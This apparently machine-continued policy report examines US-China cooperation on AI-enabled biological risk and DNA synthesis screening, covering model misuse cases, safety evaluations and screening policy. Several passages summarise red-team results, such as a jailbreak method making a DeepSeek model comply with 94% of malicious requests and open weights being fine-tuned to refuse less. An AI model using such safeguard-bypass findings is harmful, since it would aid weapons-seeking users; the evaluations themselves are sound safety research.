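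The users were in regions that Anthropic does not serve, which include China and Russia. In one of the toxin cases, Anthropic mentions international compliance assessments that raise concerns about the location's work on that class of toxins and its use of AI for biological weapons. The US State Department has made similar complaints about China, but Anthropic does not say whose assessments it means, so the similarity does not establish that the location was China.

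In the same week, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a user who tried to create a guide to developing a biological weapon, according to NTI, whose short account does not mention a country. The user's purpose sounds much clearer than in Anthropic's cases, but a single attempt does not show how common such users are or whether this one could have followed the guide.

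Anthropic did not name the countries. If any of the laboratories were in China, this spared Beijing a public accusation before the September summit, but it also gave Chinese officials nothing to investigate. Anthropic says it shared its findings on the covert platform with "government authorities", but does not say which ones. American officials may therefore know more than they could comfortably tell their Chinese counterparts.

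The cases fit poorly with the agenda that Bessent and most advocates of talks have proposed, which focuses on terrorists and criminals. Anthropic's evidence mostly concerns scientists in state-supported research. An American official who used it to show that the subject was urgent would raise the suspicion between governments that he was trying to avoid. Nathan Paxton's argument that perception may drive the danger more than capability does also applies here, because a government can recognise its own country in the evidence even when the country isn't named.

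### Testing Chinese and American models

If a terrorist can choose between models, the least careful developer matters as much as the most advanced one. American testers have repeatedly found Chinese models easier to misuse. In February 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had done worse than almost any other in Anthropic's test of whether models would give out dangerous biological information. He added that he did not think such models were dangerous yet. Amodei has an interest in the comparison, since DeepSeek competes with Anthropic, which accuses it of copying Claude.

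CAISI, the US government's model-testing centre, published a broader test that September. When its staff used a common method of getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. These figures cover harmful requests in general, not biology in particular. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which restricts China's access to chips and promotes American AI abroad.

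*An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026) tested an open-weight model that Moonshot AI had released without a safety evaluation. The researchers found Kimi K2.5 about as capable on dual-use subjects as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, but it refused significantly fewer requests related to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

Beijing would find this harder to dismiss as a competitor's complaint. However, the researchers used computer-based tests to measure what the model could do and would answer, and the Cambridge trial showed that such scores may mean little for a beginner in a laboratory. Moonshot has also released a newer model, Kimi K3. A low refusal rate also has a benefit, because a model that refuses fewer questions is more useful to vaccine researchers.

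Chinese researchers have looked for the same danger. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which sorts Chinese and foreign models into green, yellow and red zones. The laboratory placed none in the red zone, where the risk is unacceptable. But for biological and chemical risk, it could not rule out that most belonged in the yellow zone, which calls for stronger precautions, and it said that firmer claims would need more detailed work.

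That is very close to what OpenAI said the same month. The Shanghai laboratory builds its own models and may want to look responsible, but it has no reason to exaggerate a danger for the benefit of American companies. Its finding makes it hard to describe biological risk from AI as a purely American worry.

American accusations of copying complicate the question of whose models matter. If Chinese companies have trained their models on answers from American ones, as Anthropic alleges of Moonshot and DeepSeek, some of the dangerous ability may have come from the United States. A copied model may lack the original's safeguards, and it would lack the filters and monitoring on the American company's servers. China rejects the accusations, so an American delegation would find it awkward to make this argument in safety talks.

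### What changes when anyone can download the model

Anthropic found its five cases because the scientists' questions passed through its systems. If the scientists had run a downloaded model on their own computers, no company would have seen the questions.

A downloaded model may still refuse dangerous requests if its developer trained it to. But anyone with the weights and enough skill can train it further to refuse less often. The evaluators of Kimi K2.5 did this at modest cost, and China's own AI guidance acknowledges the problem.

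American companies publish open weights too. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as dangerous in biology as they could make it. Wallace and colleagues report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that even this version was less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High". They also found that it was at most slightly better at biology than the open models already available, several of which were Chinese.

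OpenAI was judging its own product, but it ran a more demanding test than most developers publish. Its second comparison, with models people can already download, is less reassuring. Each company can say that its new model adds little to what is already available, so open models could become much more capable without any single release looking like a serious step. The United States and China could deal with this only by agreeing on a fixed level of danger, because a comparison with existing models changes with every new release.

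They may not have long to do so. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, about two months after Claude Opus 4.5 appeared. If the evaluators were right that the two models had similar dual-use abilities, Anthropic's safeguards limited access to those abilities for only those two months. The real gap may be longer, because developers can tune their models to do well on familiar tests. Still, the abilities that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview and Fable 5 will probably reach open models eventually, whether an American or a Chinese company releases them.

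AI agents add to the concern. Many specialised biological tools are already free to download, but they are hard to use, which is part of what keeps amateurs from using them. An open-weight agent could provide the help that the Frontier Model Forum describes without any company monitoring its use. Several of the Forum's members sell closed models and gain commercially if governments worry about open ones, so people with no stake in that market need to check its judgment.

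### How urgent the evidence makes the subject

The evidence does not support the claim that AI already lets amateurs make biological weapons. The only large trial found no clear increase in completed work, and nobody has publicly shown that an AI model helped cause a biological attack. But the trial does not show that today's models are harmless. Developers with access to the newest models have become less confident that they are safe, and the Shanghai laboratory could not rule out the risk even for 2025 models.

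American officials have reason to worry about safeguards on Chinese models. They have less reason to treat China as the main source of the danger, because the scientists in Anthropic's cases went to considerable trouble to get access to American models. Chinese officials are right that American companies benefit from some of the warnings they issue, but those warnings may still be correct.

This evidence is enough to justify modest diplomacy, such as regular meetings where specialists compare how they test models. It would not persuade either government to open military laboratories to inspectors or forbid its companies to publish open-weight models. Those steps would require much larger concessions, and officials would want better proof that AI changes what an attacker can do.

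The two governments could get some of that proof by paying for a new version of the Cambridge trial, with current American and Chinese models and enough volunteers to detect a moderate effect. It should include people with some scientific training as well as beginners, since developers now worry about both. The organisers could again use a harmless virus, so neither country would have to reveal anything about its defences.

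## Screening DNA orders as a test of what can be agreed without inspections

Talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention failed in 2001, so any precaution that the United States and China take against biological misuse has to work without inspectors for now. Screening DNA orders is a good test because the checks take place at companies that sell to the public rather than in military laboratories. Shortly before the September talks, the newsletter ChinaTalk argued that screening belonged on the agenda.

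### How a company checks an order

A researcher who needs a particular piece of DNA usually designs the sequence on a computer and sends it to a company as text. According to NSCEB's *Gene Synthesis Security* (2024), a briefing from a commission that the US Congress set up to study biotechnology, the company or its contractor then compares the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and also checks the researcher. If nothing is wrong, the company makes and ships the DNA. Otherwise it refuses the order and may alert the authorities.

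A company needs to check both the sequence and the customer because either check can mislead on its own. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, so a worrying sequence does not prove bad intent. Software can compare sequences automatically, but someone has to find out whether a customer's laboratory exists, whether it does that kind of work and whether the person placing the order belongs to it. ChinaTalk calls this the hardest part of screening and says China may have an advantage because the country already verifies the identity of most of its population. Chinese companies would benefit less when screening foreign customers, and verifying a customer's identity does not show what the customer wants the DNA for.

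AI has also made the sequence check harder. Screening software has mostly looked for resemblance to known dangerous sequences, but AI tools can design proteins that look unfamiliar. A study in *Science* in October 2025 found that some redesigned sequences could get past the software in computer tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The researchers did not show that these designs would be dangerous, and the screening companies issued fixes before the study appeared. A US federal standard was due to change the basis for screening from resemblance to function on 13 October 2026. Eleven days before the deadline, Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had still not issued the guidance companies needed to apply the standard.

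Chinese scientists have noticed the same weakness. Wang, Sun and Zhang (2025), in *Mechanisms and applications of gene synthesis screening*, argue that regulators can no longer rely only on fixed lists of dangerous organisms, because biologists can make things that fit no existing category. They see screening as a way for regulators to watch the trade as it happens, working with the companies that make DNA and those that make DNA-printing machines.

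### Who screens already

Many companies began screening DNA orders without being legally required to. The main industry group is the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members agree to follow a common protocol. GenScript, which has close links to China, was one of its five founders, and BGI Bio-Solutions, part of BGI, joined in 2017. Chinese and American competitors have therefore accepted the same screening rules for years without any agreement between their governments. But the consortium depends on its members' fees and goodwill, and it cannot audit or punish companies that don't join.

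Smaller companies can get screening software free. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, lists several such tools. One is the Common Mechanism, from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Switzerland. Chinese companies and experts have worked with IBBIS, according to ChinaTalk.

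Advocates often say that companies with about 80% of the world's synthesis capacity already screen orders. The figure goes back at least to the consortium's founding announcement, carried in Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, in which the five founders claimed to have about 80% of world capacity. Jaime Yassif, who later signed the joint statement with the Chinese arms control association, describes the 80% as the members' estimated market share and infers that about one order in five probably goes unscreened. ChinaTalk also uses the figure for capacity, while AEI claims only a "majority".

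Shares of capacity, sales and orders can differ, since a company that makes long, expensive sequences might have a large share of sales and a small share of orders. The number has also stayed the same while the consortium's membership changed, which suggests that people have repeated it more often than they have measured it. It is reasonable to believe that companies screen most of the trade, but not that exactly a fifth of orders go unscreened.

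ChinaTalk also says, without naming a source, that China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers. That figure counts companies, so it can't be subtracted from the 80% or used to show that the unscreened orders are mostly Chinese. If the figure is roughly right, American rules alone would leave out many suppliers.

### What the law requires

American screening policy started with voluntary guidance in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy went further with its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which it wrote as part of the Biden administration's policy on AI. Researchers with federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from companies that followed the framework.

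Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. That May, he told agencies to revise or replace the framework for screening DNA orders within 90 days. The framework's status was less clear than commentators suggest when they describe it as withdrawn, as they often do. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security noted that it was still on a government website in May 2025, and the October 2026 deadline suggests that companies could not ignore federal standards.

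The replacement came on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. NTI welcomes it as a stricter system in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, because the old framework relied largely on companies' own assurances. Under the new policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test screening services. Suppliers will have to use a service that NIST has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Federally funded researchers will have to buy from suppliers on a public list. The health department will maintain that list, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. A researcher who breaks the rules could lose funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy will take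 full effect in October 2027.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers may decide to screen everyone because running two systems is inconvenient, but the policy does not require them to. Congress has not guaranteed NIST funding for the work, and a later president could rewrite the policy.

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) on 29 January, and it went to the commerce committee. The bill would require DNA suppliers across the American market to check orders and customers and undergo audits. Companies could face civil penalties of up to $750,000, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). In August, Representatives August Pfluger and Chrissy Houlahan introduced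 a narrower House bill. It keeps mandatory screening and a federal list of dangerous sequences, but leaves out the Senate bill's regulatory test programme at NIST and its review of all federal biosecurity policy.

Congress had passed neither bill by 12 November, when NTI urged the sponsors to merge them and aim for a law early in the next Congress. Any bill not passed by the start of January will lapse, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter of support in June from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and from leaders of American DNA makers. The DNA makers would have to do the screening, and the AI companies would bear little of the cost.

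ChinaTalk reported before the September talks that China has no mandatory national system either. Article 63 of China's Biosecurity Law requires government departments and military bodies to monitor the creation and transfer of organisms, toxins and technologies that terrorists could use. According to ChinaTalk, officials could plausibly interpret parts of the law as a basis for screening. But Article 63 does not specify what a DNA company must check before it ships an order.

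More recently, in November 2026, China's National Health Commission tightened its controls on human tissue and genetic data, as described in Global Times' *China issues revised rules on human genetic resources management to strengthen biosecurity*. Foreigners may not collect such material in China, and anyone exporting it needs approval. These rules protect Chinese genetic material from foreigners and do not require DNA makers to screen orders.

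### Cooperation without a bargain

ChinaTalk distinguishes two kinds of cooperation. In "contingent cooperation", each side acts only because the other has promised to act too. If two countries agree to destroy a type of missile and one secretly keeps its own, the other ends up weaker. Each side therefore needs some way to check that the other has complied, and neither the US nor China has accepted one in biology. In "demonstrated cooperation", each side does something it already wants to do and shows the other some evidence of it. MacCarthy and Schonander describe much the same thing as "parallel" action.

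Screening fits the second description fairly well. If American companies check their customers and Chinese companies don't, the United States still makes it harder for a terrorist to order dangerous DNA from an American supplier, and it hasn't given up a weapon or slowed down an AI laboratory. China would benefit from its own rules in the same way, and Xi has a strong reason to prevent an engineered outbreak that starts in China.

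Senator Tom Cotton is one of the harshest critics of China in the Senate, so his support for screening is good evidence that a politician can want it without wanting to cooperate with Beijing. His *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026) presents the bill as a way to keep American biotechnology out of the hands of "bad actors" and free of outdated rules.

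Screening seems cheap enough for the United States and China to act in parallel. ChinaTalk notes that DNA takes days to order while a drug takes years to develop, so a short check would hardly slow the industry. It also argues that the biggest companies would not screen voluntarily if doing so put them at a serious disadvantage. Yet according to NTI's summary, the preamble to the new American policy says that responsible companies have had to compete with others that skip the safeguards. Screening probably costs a large company little but is a more noticeable expense for a small one. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues for rules that cover every supplier, which would remove the advantage of skipping the checks.

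The two kinds of cooperation are not entirely separate, because the value of each country's rules depends partly on the other's. ChinaTalk itself warns that a single careless supplier can undermine the system for everyone, a DNA version of what Kyle Chan calls "safety arbitrage" in AI models. It makes sense for each government to act alone, but it gets the full benefit only if the other acts too.

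Neither government has yet required screening across its whole market, which weakens the claim that both want it anyway. Indifference may explain this better than opposition. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington, calls the subject an "orphan issue" and counts fewer than 50 people working on it full-time worldwide. Officials in either capital could easily put a subject with so few advocates behind trade and chips.

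Even without inspectors, each government could see some of what the other was doing about screening. Laws and their penalties are public. NSCEB writes of dozens of international gene synthesis providers, far fewer than the number of sites Mahley thought biological inspectors would face in the United States alone. These companies also have foreign customers, who can tell whether they are asked about their orders. None of this would reveal a state weapons programme, because a government can make its own DNA. Screening is easier to agree on largely because it does not cover state laboratories.

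### What to count

The two governments would need a way to show progress, and the choice of measure could make the same industry look careful or reckless. In a hypothetical country with ten DNA suppliers, two large ones screen every order they receive and together fill 90% of all orders, while the other eight do not screen. Screening then covers 20% of suppliers but 90% of orders.

Now suppose that the eight small companies screen and the two large ones stop.

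| Who screens | Share of suppliers that screen | Share of orders screened |
|---|---|---|
| The two large companies | 20% | 90% |
| The eight small companies | 80% | 10% |
| All ten | 100% | 100% |

A government that wanted to look good could truthfully report 90% in the first case and 80% in the second. If Washington counted orders and Beijing counted suppliers, each could suspect the other of cheating when they had only used different definitions.

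ChinaTalk thinks the share of orders is probably the more accurate measure, though companies are reluctant to disclose how many orders they receive. The share of suppliers is easier to collect, but many tiny companies can distort it. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, use the share of suppliers to set a goal for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. The first industry in the example checks nine orders in ten but would miss that goal by a wide margin.

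Counting the suppliers that screen orders is useful because someone with bad intentions has a reason to look for one that doesn't, whereas ordinary customers choose by price and quality. If eight companies don't screen, it matters little to that person that the two largest do. The share of orders screened shows how much of the normal trade is checked, while the share of suppliers that screen gives a rough idea of how many ways around the checks remain.

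Neither figure shows whether the checks work. Monrad and colleagues also want 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and NIST will test American suppliers and screening services under the new policy. Each government could test its own companies and report only the overall pass rate. That would give the other side a third number without exposing the test questions.

The two governments could also publish too much. Monrad and colleagues want policies to leave would-be attackers unsure which companies might let an order through. The governments should therefore exchange totals and keep any list of weak suppliers to themselves.

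### Gaps in coverage and secrecy about suspects

The new American policy is serious but leaves a lot out. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), an article in the newspaper China Science Daily, reports what American specialists told the journal Science about it. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified checks real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomed the policy but found some key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that it applies only inside the United States and that scientists have other ways to alter DNA. The policy also does not require anyone to replace older benchtop synthesisers, small machines that make DNA inside a laboratory.

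Chinese officials who read such reports will know they could answer an American lecture on screening by asking about private buyers in the United States. The question might annoy the American delegation, but the conversation would be useful because it would be about a gap that each side could close at home.

Some gaps are harder to close separately. A company normally sees only its own orders, so it may miss a pattern that would be obvious across the orders of several companies in different countries. The Senate bill would have suppliers support a way of spotting such patterns without exposing customers' private data. Doing this across borders would require much more trust than exchanging totals, and ChinaTalk describes it as a later and more contingent stage of cooperation.

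Flagged orders are the most sensitive information in the system. Under the American policy, verified screening services will report them to federal authorities such as the FBI. If an American company turned away a dangerous customer, a warning to Chinese suppliers could stop him from buying from them instead. But officials might not know whether he worked for a state, just as they might not know this about suspicious chatbot users.

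ChinaTalk expects both governments to deal with suspicious customers privately at first, and doubts that Beijing would want to admit how many it had. It suggests that the governments could still report how many orders their companies send for human review. Officials would need to interpret that number carefully, because it depends on how strictly companies screen orders as well as on how many customers are suspicious. A count could be high only because the software is cautious and stops many vaccine researchers, or low because the screening is careless. If newspapers in either country reported the number as a count of bioterrorists, officials would soon find reasons to lower it.

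### Whether separate laws need a dialogue

If each country can act alone, it may not need to discuss screening with the other. The White House issued its November policy without waiting for China. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules could spread screening worldwide without diplomacy, because foreign companies would have to comply to sell to American customers. The Senate bill would apply to every supplier that does.

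This would probably influence Chinese companies with large export businesses, but it would have much less effect on those that sell mainly in China. Washington is also weakening this incentive by pushing Chinese biotechnology companies out of the American market. If the White House puts BGI on the first BIOSECURE list, BGI will have less American business to protect. Chinese companies may also be wary of the reporting rules, since an order from an American customer could lead them to share information with the FBI.

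A dialogue could bring modest benefits on practical matters and would require little of either country. Specialists could compare which sequences each country treats as dangerous and what companies should ask their customers, so that a supplier working in both markets would not have to follow conflicting instructions. They could also agree on how to measure screening coverage. The Common Mechanism could give them a shared technical starting point that neither government owns.

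Talks also carry a risk, which ChinaTalk's argument omits, that once screening is on the agenda, a government will treat it as a concession and delay a rule it would otherwise have adopted until the other side offers something in return. A sensible precaution would then depend on how the trade negotiations were going. Both sides could reduce this risk by announcing their domestic plans first and using the talks only to compare them.

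ChinaTalk advises against taking screening to the Biological Weapons Convention or the World Health Organization, where it would get caught up in old disputes over cheating and inspections. But an agreement between only two countries would not cover the whole market, and Beijing prefers larger forums. Hopkins describes separate efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and recommends that American rules follow the technical standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). An ISO standard for DNA companies may suit both governments better than a treaty, because engineers from many countries can write it without deciding who broke the ban on biological weapons, and Washington and Beijing could each put it into their own law.
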